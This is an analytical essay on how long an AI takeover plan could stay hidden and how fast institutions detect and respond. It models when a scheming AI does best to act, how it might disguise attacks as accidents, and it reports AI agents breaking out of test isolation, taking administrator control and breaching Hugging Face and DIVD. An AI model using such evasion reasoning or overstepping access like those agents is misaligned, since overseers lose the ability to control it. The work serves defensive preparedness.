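The timing argument needs only the claim that defenders can see a sign of a takeover plan and misread it. That claim could turn out false, for example if tests of AI systems became so reliable that a single flag was conclusive. A theory would be impossible to refute if it took an absence of signs to show that the AI is hiding, and plentiful signs to show that people are failing to understand them. That objection is fair against anyone who treats a week without signs as evidence of a plot, but it doesn't apply to the timing argument.

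A gradual takeover is harder still to detect, because there may be no particular step to recognise. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this kind of risk "accumulative", as opposed to "decisive". As The Debrief describes it, small AI-related harms weaken society's resilience until some critical event sets off an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think this is less likely than a decisive catastrophe, but accepts that the hypothesis needs more support. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* also lists sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks.

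A gradual takeover in the strict sense requires AI systems that push the process along against human wishes. For years, outside observers might be unable to distinguish this from people freely handing over decisions for convenience, which involves no takeover plan to interrupt.

The visible phase of a gradual takeover could be very long, but whether defenders stop the takeover in that time depends on what prompts them to act. Suppose that AI systems run 10 per cent of some vital service today, that their share grows by 4 percentage points a year, and that humans can't take the service back once it reaches 90 per cent. The visible phase is then 20 years. A regulator who looks for sudden jumps, say 10 points in a year, will never act. One who has decided in advance to act at 50 per cent will do so after 10 years, with 10 years left. The second regulator can act in time with the same information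 because the limit was fixed before everyone got used to AI's growing share.

People might also resist without a regulator. If AI systems visibly took a growing share of money and power, companies could train competing systems that took less, and governments would be unlikely to welcome powerful agents that answered to nobody. The optimistic view is that people lose a little control once and keep the rest, while the pessimistic view is that they accept a small loss every year because the benefits are large. If they lost 5 per cent of their remaining control each year, they would have less than half of it left after 14 years. This calculation doesn't show which view is right, but it does show that the size of the yearly loss matters less than whether the losses ever stop.

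### Preparation is not free

The worked examples so far treat the hidden phase as perfectly hidden, which makes its length irrelevant. A more realistic assumption is that each month of preparation carries some small risk of discovery. If the risk is q per month, and the months are independent of each other, the chance of getting through n months undiscovered is

(1 − q)ⁿ

At a 2 per cent monthly risk, the chance of 36 undiscovered months is 0.98³⁶, or 0.48. A plan that looks very safe from one month to the next is more likely than not to come out within three years. The chance depends heavily on both numbers:

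| Monthly risk of discovery | 6 months | 1 year | 3 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| 2% | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| 5% | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.002 |

So total length matters to some extent, and an AI would gain something by preparing faster. P_I for the visible phase leaves out these early discoveries, so on this point it understates the defenders' chances. But the 2 per cent figure is only an illustration, and nobody knows the real one.

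The nearest thing to a measurement concerns human secrets. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, the physicist David Robert Grimes (2016) estimated how quickly conspiracies leak. He assumed that everyone in on a secret has the same small chance of giving it away each year, and he calculated that chance from three secrets that came to light: the US National Security Agency surveillance programme that Edward Snowden exposed (at most about 30,000 people, 6 years of secrecy), the Tuskegee syphilis study (6,700 people, 25 years) and a scandal over forensic evidence at the FBI (500 people, 6 years).

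Grimes's lowest estimate was about 4 leaks per million people per year. At that rate, a secret known to no more than about 2,500 people has less than a 5 per cent chance of exposure over five years. Reaching the 2 per cent a month in the table above would take about 68,000 people. The FBI case gives a rate 60 times higher, at which about 1,100 people would be enough. The estimate isn't very solid, because it varies this much depending on which of three cases one picks.

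The leak rate may be too high because all three secrets came out, and secrets that never came out can't be in the sample. But the rate per person who knew may be too low, because 30,000 was roughly the agency's entire staff, most of whom presumably knew nothing about the programme. Grimes's formula also gives a total chance of exposure that eventually falls if the group of conspirators shrinks fast enough, which is impossible because a secret that is out stays out.

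Even a perfect estimate of how often human conspirators leak might not apply to AI. Copies of an AI system don't retire, get drunk or fall out with their employer. Grimes's formula also assumes that conspirators are independent of one another, and copies aren't. A thousand copies of one system might all keep a secret, or might all give it away under the same questioning, so we can't infer much from the number of copies. Developers can also test an AI system and read records of its work as often as they like, which nobody could do with the staff of the National Security Agency.

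Grimes's estimate might fit the humans involved better. RAND thinks the AI would need human help, and helpers who knew they were assisting a takeover could reveal it. People who aren't helping the AI could also reveal what they know. In *AI 2027*, the public learns about Agent-4 when someone leaks a memo, and the more people who know about a worrying test result, the harder it is for a company to keep it secret.

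### Could an AI simply wait?

Yampolskiy argues that people worry too much about sudden takeovers. An advanced AI might be functionally immortal, so a few decades might mean little to it. It could spend that time gathering resources and trust while people came to depend on it for energy, money, health care and government. By the time it acted openly, resistance would be negligible.

If the risk of discovery is a constant 2 per cent a month, this plan has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of staying undiscovered for 30 years. To have an even chance, the AI would need to keep the monthly risk below about 0.2 per cent throughout.

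But the risk may not be constant. Yampolskiy's AI becomes more trusted and more necessary over time, and people tend not to investigate what they can't do without. Suppose the monthly risk of discovery starts at 2 per cent and halves every year. Then the AI's chance of going undiscovered for three years is 0.65, compared with 0.48 if the risk stays at 2 per cent. Its chance of never being discovered is 0.62, because nearly all the risk comes in the first few years. Yampolskiy's argument therefore depends on whether scrutiny of AI systems fades as people get used to them. It may well fade, but it might also increase as testing methods improve and accidents make people more suspicious.

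An AI system that waits may lose its chance even if nobody discovers its plan, because its developers may replace it with a newer model, cancel the project, or retrain it. In *AI 2027*, for example, Agent-4 arrives in September and Agent-5 has replaced it by November. Retraining is a risk that human plotters don't face. It might change the AI's goals, and the AI that eventually took power would then pursue different ones.

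Suppose, as a simple model, that an AI's takeover attempt would succeed with probability 0.1 today, and that each month of waiting adds 0.02, up to a maximum of 0.9. If the only risk of waiting is a 2 per cent chance of discovery each month, the AI does best to wait the full 40 months until it reaches 0.9. Its overall chance of success, allowing for the risk of discovery before then, is 0.40.

If the AI also faces a 3 per cent monthly chance of replacement or retraining, its best time to act moves from month 40 to month 15, when an attempt would succeed with probability 0.4. The overall chance of takeover falls to 0.19. The risk of replacement therefore makes takeover less likely, but it also leads the AI to make an attempt before it is ready. A failed early attempt would be dangerous, but it would give defenders a warning that is very hard to misread.

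These benefits shrink if the replacement has the same goals as its predecessor, because the plan then continues, as it does when Agent-5 replaces Agent-4 in *AI 2027*. The benefits also depend on the AI weighing its chances sensibly. A less careful system might attack too early or wait too long.

Until humans can no longer stop an AI, each month it waits also brings some risk of discovery, replacement or retraining. After that, these risks are gone and it loses almost nothing by waiting. The systems in *AI 2027* wait two and a half years after the last month in which humans had a real chance to stop them. If an AI did wait for decades, most of the wait would probably come after humans had lost their chance to stop it.

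## How long do institutions take to notice an attack and act on it?

Organisations often take days or weeks to notice an attack, and they can lose much more time before acting on it. In computer intrusions, most of the delay comes before the company notices anything, whereas governments facing an invasion have often had plenty of warning and lost time deciding what to do. Defenders against an AI takeover could be delayed in both ways, but nobody has timed their response. The nearest evidence comes from computer security, public health and defence.

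### Six steps from a sign to a response

Detection time and response time together cover six steps:

1. Noticing: someone sees the sign.
2. Confirming: they rule out a fault, a test or a false alarm.
3. Attributing: they work out who or what is behind it.
4. Finding authority: they establish who may order a response, and reach that person.
5. Agreeing: everyone with a say accepts the order.
6. Carrying out: the response takes effect.

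The first two steps make up detection time and the other four make up response time. The steps form their own critical path. The defenders in the 20/12/5 example needed 3 days to recognise a sign and 7 to stop the plan. Suppose the 7 days consist of 3 for attribution, half a day to find the right official, a day and a half to agree, and 2 days to act. If the response doesn't depend on who the attacker is, the defenders can work on attribution while they do everything else, which shortens the 7 days to 4.

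Few records give times for all six steps. Most give only a start and an end time, and the starting point varies. A security company starts counting when an intruder gets in, an epidemiologist when an outbreak begins, and a company repairing its software when it finds the flaw. The figures below are therefore hard to compare, even when they are all in days.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

Computer intrusion is the one field here where people routinely time both the attackers and the defenders. The usual measure for defenders is dwell time, the time from entry to detection. Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins, publishes the median every year. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) puts it at 14 days for 2025, up from 11 for 2024. The median was 122 days for spies, and also for North Korean IT workers, who get inside by taking jobs at the companies they target. An AI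 working for its own developer would also be an insider, so 122 days may be the better guide.

Mandiant's figures come from more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025, but Kutscher doesn't say how many cases that includes. The figures cover only the break-ins that Mandiant investigated.

According to the website Fixed Intel, Mandiant's median dwell time, the time an intruder is present before being detected, fell from 146 days in 2015 to 10 days in 2023. Better defence is probably not the only reason. A ransomware gang reveals itself when it demands money, so the median also falls if more attackers are quick to do so. In 2025, victims found the first evidence themselves in 52 per cent of Mandiant's cases, and an outside party told them in 34 per cent. Defenders against an AI takeover can't count on an outside party that knows more than they do.

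These figures exclude intruders who haven't been found yet, just as Grimes's estimate of how fast conspiracies leak excluded secrets that hadn't been discovered.

Discovery times vary widely in an older public dataset. Farhang and Grossklags found an exact discovery time for 150 cases, all from 2016 or earlier. The times ranged from 10 hours to 6 years, although they suspect that the 6-year case has the wrong start date. The mean was 198 days, but about 72 per cent of the cases were discovered sooner, because a few very slow ones raise the mean.

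The distribution of detection times is more useful than the mean because it gives roughly the probability of detection by a given day. Defenders found 23 per cent of these intruders within 20 days and 33 per cent within 60. If an attacker needed 60 days after entry to finish, defenders like these would notice in time in about one attempt in three, even if they could respond instantly. The true chance would be lower, because the dataset contains only intrusions that somebody eventually discovered.

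Noticing an attack took much longer than cleaning up after it. In the 58 cases with a usable figure, containment took 10.5 days on average, and 22 per cent were contained within a day. These figures are shaky because the database defines containment time as running from the attacker's first entry, but many of the recorded times are shorter than the discovery time for the same case, which is impossible under that definition. Farhang and Grossklags think people recorded the time they spent on recovery instead.

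They found only four cases with exact times for both the theft of data and its discovery:

| Data left after | Discovery after |
|---|---|
| 2 days | 15 days |
| 7 days | 10 days |
| 2 weeks | 1 month |
| 2 months | 1 year |

In all four cases, the thieves finished before the institution noticed and acted. That is too few cases to establish a rate, but a larger sample would have to look very different to be reassuring.

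Sometimes an institution's software detects an attack but nobody reviews the alert. In July 2024, intruders were inside the network of a US federal agency, and the agency's software raised an alert on 15 July. According to DHInsights, nobody reviewed it, and security staff began to contain the intrusion only after further warnings on 31 July. The detection time, counted from the 15 July alert, was therefore 16 days. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, helped with the response and found that staff did not review alerts continuously. In the IAEA's terms, the sensor worked but the assessment failed, so the probability of detection on 15 July was zero.

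CISA also found that the agency had never practiced its incident response plan, which slowed the later steps too. According to DHInsights, delays left investigators unable to see parts of the network, so they took longer to confirm how the intruders had kept their access and to fully contain them.

### How fast intruders move

CrowdStrike, another security company, measures breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to move from the first computer entered to another. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminal intruders took 29 minutes on average in 2025, and the fastest took 27 seconds. The average was 65 per cent faster than in 2024, which implies about 48 minutes that year. In one intrusion, the intruder began transferring data out within four minutes of entry.

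The first average that CrowdStrike published was 1 hour and 58 minutes, for 2017. That average covers intruders in general, but the 2025 average covers only criminals, so comparing them doesn't show that intruders have become four times faster.

TechTarget's *CrowdStrike report says breakout time for threat actors is increasing* reports that the average for all intruders rose to 4 hours and 37 minutes in 2018, partly because more slow-moving groups turned up in the data. Russian groups took about 19 minutes, Chinese groups about 4 hours and criminals nearly 10 hours. Criminals have therefore become about 20 times faster since 2018, if CrowdStrike still measures them in the same way. But 29 minutes is not a new speed for the best human teams, since Russian groups were already faster than that eight years ago.

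The 2018 averages for different groups are based on more than 30,000 break-in attempts that CrowdStrike stopped. They leave out intruders CrowdStrike failed to see, who may have been the most skilful.

In 2018 CrowdStrike advised its customers to detect an intruder in 1 minute, investigate in 10 and fix the problem in 60. The average criminal in 2025 reached a second machine in 29 minutes. Even if the 60 minutes include the first 11, a defender who takes the full hour is 31 minutes too late to prevent that, and would instead have to contain the intruder within 18 minutes of finishing the investigation. Against the intruder who took 27 seconds, even detection within 1 minute could come too late.

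Stopping an intruder becomes much harder after breakout, when they reach a second machine, but defenders often still win. Comparing dwell time with breakout time therefore can't alone show whether a plan would succeed before defenders stopped it. The median dwell time of 14 days is about 700 times the average breakout time of 29 minutes, but many intruders need far longer than 29 minutes to do what they came to do.

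Some criminals specialise in getting into a network and then pass the access to another group, which does the serious damage. Mandiant's second measure of speed is the time between entry and this hand-off, and it is more useful than the first for understanding how a plan gets faster. According to Kutscher, the median fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

Handovers between criminal groups have become much faster because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the original break-in. The second group then has nothing to set up. This moves the work to an earlier stage, where defenders are more likely to dismiss it as a minor infection. An AI planning a takeover could shorten its visible phase in the same way, without doing any step faster.

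### Knowing about a weakness and not fixing it

Some delays come after an institution has learned of the problem. When attackers start to use a flaw in common software, CISA adds it to a public list of flaws known to be under attack. Organizations that run the software then know what is wrong and only have to install the repair, without working out who is attacking.

CyberScoop reports that, in a 2026 study by the telecoms company Verizon, the median time to fully repair a security flaw after detecting it was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. The study covered more than 13,000 organisations, which fully repaired only 26 per cent of the critical flaws in the study, down from 38 per cent a year earlier. Since most of these flaws were not fully repaired, the 43-day median probably covers only those that were, in which case the typical flaw stays open for longer.

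Much of the evidence comes from Qualys, a security company that sells software for finding and fixing such flaws. Abbasi (2026) says in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that Qualys contributed more than a billion anonymous repair records over four years of reports. Qualys has a commercial interest in bad news about repairs, but its dataset is far larger than any for the other delays discussed here.

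Attackers need much less time. CrowdStrike found that 88 per cent of the attacks on software flaws it observed began within 48 hours of somebody publishing a working demonstration (eSecurity Planet, *Black Hat 2026*, 2026). Chinese groups began theirs within 24 hours (CrowdStrike, 2026). Mandiant's average time to exploitation is about minus 7 days, because attackers often use a flaw before the software's maker has released a fix.

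A defender who installs the repair after 43 days may therefore be around six weeks late, despite knowing about the danger throughout. Most of the delay is in installing the repair, because organisations have many flaws to fix and too few people, and some have to stop important systems to do it. A company that took 43 days to carry out a decision about an AI system would take longer than the entire 35-day visible phase in the first example.

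### Twenty-eight hours at a Dutch institute

On 21 September 2026, an AI agent broke into the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), an organisation of mostly volunteer researchers who look for security flaws and warn the people affected. The reported timings are unusually complete. Detection took 19 minutes, the first response came 19 hours later, and containment took another 9 hours. About two thirds of the total, a little over 28 hours, passed between detection and the first response.

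Instant detection would have shortened the total by only 19 minutes, leaving 28 hours. If DIVD had responded at once, the total would have fallen to about 9 hours and 20 minutes.

Help Net Security's *AI agent used Zammad zero-days to breach Dutch vulnerability disclosure non-profit* (2026) quotes DIVD's account that the agent gained full control of the first system in seconds and decided each next step by itself. The agent was also loud, messy and prone to mistakes, and its own comments helped DIVD reconstruct what it had done. Nineteen minutes is therefore the detection time for a careless attacker, and a careful one might have stayed hidden for much longer.

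DIVD still limited the damage. It credits the work of its IT and response staff after detection and the division of its network into separate parts, which slowed the agent. This is delay in the IAEA's sense, and it counted because it came after the first sign of the attack. The agent had already read and copied some data by then. DIVD is still looking for other traces and assumes the agent got in wherever it can't prove otherwise.

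Without waiting to find out who was behind the agent, DIVD contained it, told the Dutch data protection authority and the national cybersecurity centre, and discussed its options with the police. According to Help Net Security, it is unknown whether the agent was part of a larger attack or of a test of what such agents can do.

Nobody outside DIVD knows exactly why the first response took 19 hours. DIVD is an organisation of volunteers and may have had nobody on duty. The head of an IT services company, cited in *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability* (Muncaster, 2026), says organisations need to know in advance who may order containment, which would suggest that the delay came from finding someone with the authority to order it. Muncaster dates the first suspicion to 24 September, but the public case list of DIVD CSIRT, the institute's response team, starts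 the case on 22 September, which fits an attack on the 21st and a first response 19 hours later.

This is only one case, and DIVD, a small organisation, isn't a good model for a leading AI company with staff on call. However, its people are security specialists, and they had a working alarm.

### How quickly health authorities catch outbreaks

Epidemiologists have a target that splits the delay in much the same way. In *7-1-7* (*The Lancet*, 2021), former US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention director Tom Frieden and colleagues proposed that countries detect an outbreak within 7 days of its start, notify public health authorities within 1 day, and complete the first response measures within 7 more. Meeting all three targets takes at most 15 days.

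Bochner and colleagues (2023) tested this on 41 outbreaks and other health emergencies in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda between 2018 and 2022. The results were:

| Part of the target | Events that met it |
|---|---|
| Detect in 7 days | 22 of 41 (54%) |
| Notify in 1 day | 29 of 41 (71%) |
| Respond in 7 days | 20 of 41 (49%) |
| All three | 11 of 41 (27%) |

If success at one step had no bearing on the others, only about 19 per cent of the events would have met all three targets. In fact 27 per cent did, which suggests that places that notice quickly also tend to respond quickly, although 41 events are too few to be sure. Most of the failures were in noticing the event or carrying out the response. Telling the right authority was the easiest step, probably because health workers have a standing list of diseases to report and a known office to report them to.

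Detection and response are much slower when the disease is unexpected or the decision is international. The first known patient in the West African Ebola epidemic fell ill in Guinea in December 2013. Laboratories identified Ebola about three months later, in March 2014, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency on 8 August, after another four and a half months. The second delay came after everyone knew there was an epidemic, while institutions decided how serious it was and who should do what about it.

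The WHO's emergency committee on Covid-19 met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and could not agree on whether to recommend declaring an emergency. It met again a week later and recommended doing so, and the WHO declared one on 30 January. A week is short for an international body, but if cases double every three days, they grow fivefold in that time.

An outbreak is in one way easier to counter than an AI would be, because a virus doesn't hide on purpose or react to the investigation. But infections multiply whether or not anyone has made a plan, while an AI that wanted to stay hidden might have to move slowly.

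### When governments have the warning and don't act

*Surprise Attack* (1982), by the political scientist Richard Betts, concludes that defenders usually had warning of sudden military attacks but were surprised because their leaders didn't believe it or didn't act on it soon enough. Warnings tend to be ambiguous, some earlier ones have proved false, and mobilising an army is expensive and may provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. Betts's argument is mainly about confirming a warning and agreeing on a response, and it suggests that better intelligence alone wouldn't fix the problem.

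One standard case is Egypt and Syria's attack on Israel in October 1973. Both armies had been building up near the front lines in plain view. Israel had gone on alert that spring, but no attack came. In the autumn, Israel's intelligence service thought war was unlikely. Before dawn on 6 October, a well-placed source warned that the attack would come that day. Prime Minister Golda Meir met her advisers at about eight, and they disagreed about how many reservists to call up. She approved a large mobilisation by mid-morning. The attack came at about two in the afternoon, several hours earlier than the source had said.

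In 1973, Israel's plans assumed at least 48 hours' notice, because reservists needed that long to reach the front. The final warning gave about 10 hours. Even if Israel's leaders had made the right decision in five minutes, they would have saved perhaps two hours and still had far less time than they needed. Israel lost more time in the preceding days, when the enemy troops were visible but the people watching them had a reassuring explanation for their presence. Like the committee in *AI 2027*, Israel's leaders could see the evidence that mattered.

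Recognizing an attack doesn't help if nobody can respond to it. The 2014 hijacking of Ethiopian Airlines flight ET-702 is an unusually clear example. The co-pilot announced the hijacking himself, so detection took almost no time, but the Swiss Air Force wasn't on duty yet. Farhang and Grossklags add that it didn't fly during lunch breaks or at weekends either. Italian and French fighters escorted the plane for part of its route. Although the gap had been known since that morning, Switzerland did not have armed jets on alert around the clock until the end of 2020, nearly seven years later.

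Governments can act within minutes when they have spent decades preparing for a particular attack. A missile launched from Russia would reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and one from a nearby submarine would arrive sooner. Warning crews need some of that time to check the data, so analysts usually estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to be briefed and decide. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs about having six minutes.

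The American nuclear launch system can respond quickly because it leaves out most of the steps that cause delay. Only a few countries could launch a nuclear attack, so attribution is mostly done in advance. The president alone can order a launch, so no committee has to agree, and crews are always on duty to carry out the order. Officers still have to confirm that an attack is real, and the warning system has given false alarms. In November 1979, American warning computers showed a large Soviet attack because someone had loaded data from a training exercise, and officers needed several minutes to establish that no missiles were coming.

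People can go from a warning to a nuclear launch order in minutes, but only by giving one person enormous power and accepting some risk of a catastrophic mistake. This is evidence only about decisions, and a launch isn't a good model for stopping a takeover, since it punishes the attacker without stopping the missiles already on their way.

### Who may act against an AI, and how fast?

Gruetzemacher (2026) notes in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that most work directly relevant to responding to an AI that has escaped control appeared within the previous year. This includes a RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani and colleagues, 2025), which Gruetzemacher describes as emphasising the readiness of organisations and coordination between the many parties involved. A second RAND study, by Boudreaux and colleagues, covers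 the institutions that would have to exist before anyone could respond.

The field doesn't yet have an agreed definition of loss of control, which is a problem for the second of the six steps. A company and a government using different definitions could look at the same AI system and disagree about whether there was anything to confirm.

Gruetzemacher's own framework is mainly about who may act. It separates accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to follow, from adversarial cases, in which an AI deliberately undermines human control. For accidents, Gruetzemacher wants automatic circuit breakers, like rules that halt stock trading when prices collapse or systems that shut down a nuclear reactor. People set the threshold beforehand, so no one has to give permission when the system crosses it.

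For adversarial cases, people would decide, and each more drastic step would need a higher authority. There are three classes:

| Class | What defenders may do | Who has to act or approve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Watch more closely, isolate systems, shut down up to one data centre | In easy cases, the developer alone |
| 1 | Cut off groups of data centres or parts of the network | Authorities with power over infrastructure, in several countries if needed |
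| 2 | Shut down power and production | The highest political level |

Gruetzemacher doesn't estimate how long any of these steps would take, but the framework suggests where the delays would be. Class 2 measures would probably affect billions of people through the loss of medical care, food and water, so Gruetzemacher requires extremely high confidence that the threat is real, and admits that defenders may be unlikely to reach it quickly. Confirming the threat would then be the slowest step in the case where a false alarm or a missed attack would do the most harm.

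Becoming confident enough to act takes time. In the earlier example of monthly tests for scheming, a government that acted on the first flag instead of the third would save two months, but most of the systems it shut down would be harmless. That would be unacceptable for a national power grid, though it might be reasonable for a single data centre. Gruetzemacher similarly suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the threshold for using a measure should be roughly proportional to the damage the measure would do.

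Attribution also matters more under this framework than it did for DIVD, because defenders have to know whether they face an accident or an adversary before they know which procedure applies, and therefore who has authority. Gruetzemacher recognises that this distinction is important at the moment of detection, but leaves detection and verification out of the framework. An AI that could make its attack look like an accident might trigger nothing more than an automatic circuit breaker, which people would reset once things seemed calm.

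The framework uses a fast procedure for accidents and a slow one for adversaries, though an adversary is the one that can exploit a delay. Gruetzemacher's reasons are that an automatic shutdown of critical infrastructure could be a disaster if it went off by mistake, and that an intelligent opponent can learn to stay just below a fixed threshold. The framework allows exceptions, including circuit breakers with extreme thresholds for when the AI has already damaged people's ability to respond, and standing orders for when nobody can reach the officials in charge.

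Gruetzemacher also describes a short period when a capable AI has just become independent but hasn't yet spread to enough machines to survive losing some of them. Defenders could still stop it then by shutting down a few identifiable computers. They would have to complete the whole defence within that period, and Gruetzemacher thinks some kinds of loss of control could happen faster than people can make decisions. If the period lasted a day, DIVD's 28 hours would be too long, even though DIVD detected its attacker in 19 minutes.

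Once the AI has spread across borders, no single country could manage the incident without violating the sovereignty of others. Gruetzemacher lists the need for international coordination as a gap in the framework. The WHO's committee took a week to agree on a declaration that did not itself shut anything down, and governments might well need longer to decide whether to cut off one another's networks.

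No one has measured how long institutions take to notice and respond to an AI takeover attempt. The closest evidence comes from incidents in which AI developers' own agents acted without permission, but these were small compared with a takeover. Until there are timed drills, estimates for AI have to rely on evidence from other institutions.

### The delays side by side

The figures below mix medians, targets and single cases, and they are measured from different starting points. This makes them better for comparing where each kind of institution loses time than for ranking institutions by speed.

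| Institution | Delay | Evidence | Step that dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with an intruder | 14 days (median) from entry to discovery; 122 for spies and false employees | Mandiant's own investigations, 2025; number of cases not given | Noticing |
| Victims of older break-ins | 198 days (mean) from entry to discovery | 150 public cases up to 2016, from Farhang and Grossklags | Noticing |
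| US federal agency | 16 days from first alert to the start of containment | One case, July 2024 | Noticing, as nobody read the alert |
| Organisations repairing known flaws | 43 days (median) from finding the flaw to full repair | More than 13,000 organisations, from Verizon | Carrying out |
| DIVD | About 28 hours from attack to containment | One case, September 2026 | Probably finding authority, or anyone on duty |
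| Health authorities | Target of 15 days; 27% of events met every part | 41 events in five countries, from Bochner and colleagues | Noticing and carrying out, about equally |
| WHO, Ebola | About 7 months from first patient to declared emergency | One epidemic, 2013–14 | Agreeing |
| Israel before the 1973 war | About 10 hours' firm warning, with 48 needed | One case | Confirming, then carrying out |
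| Swiss Air Force, ET-702 | No response before the plane landed | One case, 2014 | Carrying out |
| US president, nuclear launch | Under 10 minutes to decide | Analysts' estimates; never tested in a real attack | Confirming |
| Governments facing a rogue AI | Unknown | None; frameworks only | Probably confirming and agreeing |

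## How quickly were AI agents that acted without permission caught?

In the best-documented case, most of the delay came after people had noticed that something was wrong. AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, first got onto the internet without permission on 26 May 2026. On 19 July, 54 days later, OpenAI began shutting down the test its agents were taking. Before then, the agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's monitoring software had raised an alarm two weeks before the break-in, but staff decided the test could go on.

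An incident like this has six important moments: the first unauthorised act, the first alarm, recognition that an AI was responsible, containment, notice to those affected, and public disclosure. Only the first four show how fast the defenders were. Notice and disclosure affect whether the AI is stopped in time only if the people informed can help stop it.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well AI models can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation. According to its technical report of 26 August, 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any model, and stuck agents often looked for help outside their test environment. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers. About 1,200 agents were involved, and they exchanged messages on an unauthorised board.

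OpenAI's report gives many times to the minute, in UTC, so the two companies can go on the same set of clocks:

| Moment | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| First unauthorised act | 8 May (failed attempt), 26 May (first success) | 11 July, 04:38 |
| First alarm | Around 26 May (staff), 27 June (software) | During the weekend of 11–12 July |
| Recognition that an AI was responsible | 27 June for the activity inside OpenAI, 20 July for the break-in | By 16 July |
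| Containment | Began 19 July, 17:37 | 13 July, by about 14:14 |
| Notice to those affected | 20 July | 16 July |
| Public disclosure | 21 July | 16 July |

Published accounts give different lengths for the attack because they count from different events. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's own reconstruction, which runs from 9 July to 13 July. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to 11–13 July. Both are right:

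| Counting from | To | Length |
|---|---|---|
| First unauthorised internet access, 26 May, 18:24 | OpenAI starts stopping the test, 19 July, 17:37 | 54 days, with a break in early July |
| Internet access regained, 8 July, 00:06 | Last recorded action against Hugging Face, 13 July, 14:14 | 5 days 14 hours |
| First action that Hugging Face recovered, 9 July, 02:28 | The same | 4 days 12 hours |
| First confirmed entry to Hugging Face's systems, 11 July, 04:38 | The same | 2 days 10 hours |

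Hugging Face had little chance of seeing anything outside the two and a half days in the last row, because the agents spent the first two days of the campaign on other people's computers. OpenAI could have seen all 54 days, and it was also the defender that could switch the agents off. A plan can therefore be visible to one defender for longer than to another.

The agents' pace varied from day to day. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), 1,135 of the roughly 17,600 recovered actions took place on 10 July, when the agents were mostly looking around, and 7,677 on 11 July, about one every 11 seconds. An estimate of their speed based on 10 July would have been nearly seven times too low for the next day.

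### Four warnings at OpenAI

An internal team at OpenAI was the first to notice anything. Around 26 May, it saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission, but the agents carried on.

On 27 June, OpenAI's monitoring software raised an alert about suspicious activity on its research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were exchanging messages. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. The alert was the first formal alarm, nearly two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face.

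A third warning came by accident, when the agents used one internal service so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service. They opened a security incident at 19:50 and had a rebuilt service online five and a half hours later. The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, 47 hours after the rebuild, agents were on the internet again.

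OpenAI could act within hours when it thought it had a security problem, but on 5 July it repaired the service and let the same kind of agent return to the same kind of test. According to its report, the leaders responsible for detection and response were not then aware of the message board or its significance, although responders had come across the board eight days earlier.

Knowing that an AI was responsible may even have made the activity look less alarming. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack things, so an agent attacking the wrong thing can look like a fault in the test. This is a guess about the staff's thinking, but it would explain why they let the run continue after tracing the alert to ExploitGym on 27 June.

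The fourth warning, on 19 July, led OpenAI to stop the test. If each of the first three warnings had independently had a 50 per cent chance of making OpenAI shut the agents down, all three would have failed one time in eight. But the same company read them all, probably with the same expectations about what its agents would do, so three failures in a row were much more likely than that.

### Why OpenAI identified its own agents only on 20 July

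Hugging Face was the first to recognise the break-in as an attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the company's AI-assisted detection, which uses a language model to separate real signals from the daily noise in its security data. According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security tools had already reacted during the attack, but nobody had put their alerts together or raised their priority.

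Hugging Face said on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". If that means Monday 13 July, detection took at least 43 hours from the first entry, and containment took at most 14 hours more. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, relaying the *Wall Street Journal*, says Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, but the *Journal*'s text, as quoted by the website OODA Loop, counts the two days from the break-in. Either way, Hugging Face was much faster than the 14-day median for ordinary intrusions.

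By 16 July, Hugging Face knew that it had been dealing with an autonomous AI agent, but didn't know whose it was. One clue came from Thomas Wolf, a co-founder, who noticed that the intruder was looking at cybersecurity datasets, which a human thief couldn't easily sell. An AI that wanted money or access, as human intruders do, would not have stood out in this way.

OpenAI got in touch on 17 July, according to its report. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. OpenAI was asking, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its own data.

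At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring software raised an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. These attacks had not contributed to the break-in at Hugging Face, and at first OpenAI saw no connection. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored outside OpenAI, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because its intruder had stolen them. Its investigation had also found the name of one of OpenAI's servers.

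Attribution took seven days from the end of the attack and required the two companies to share information, because OpenAI's internal alert didn't identify a victim and Hugging Face's evidence didn't identify the attacker. OpenAI could have saved about three days by checking its own agents in response to the statement of 16 July.

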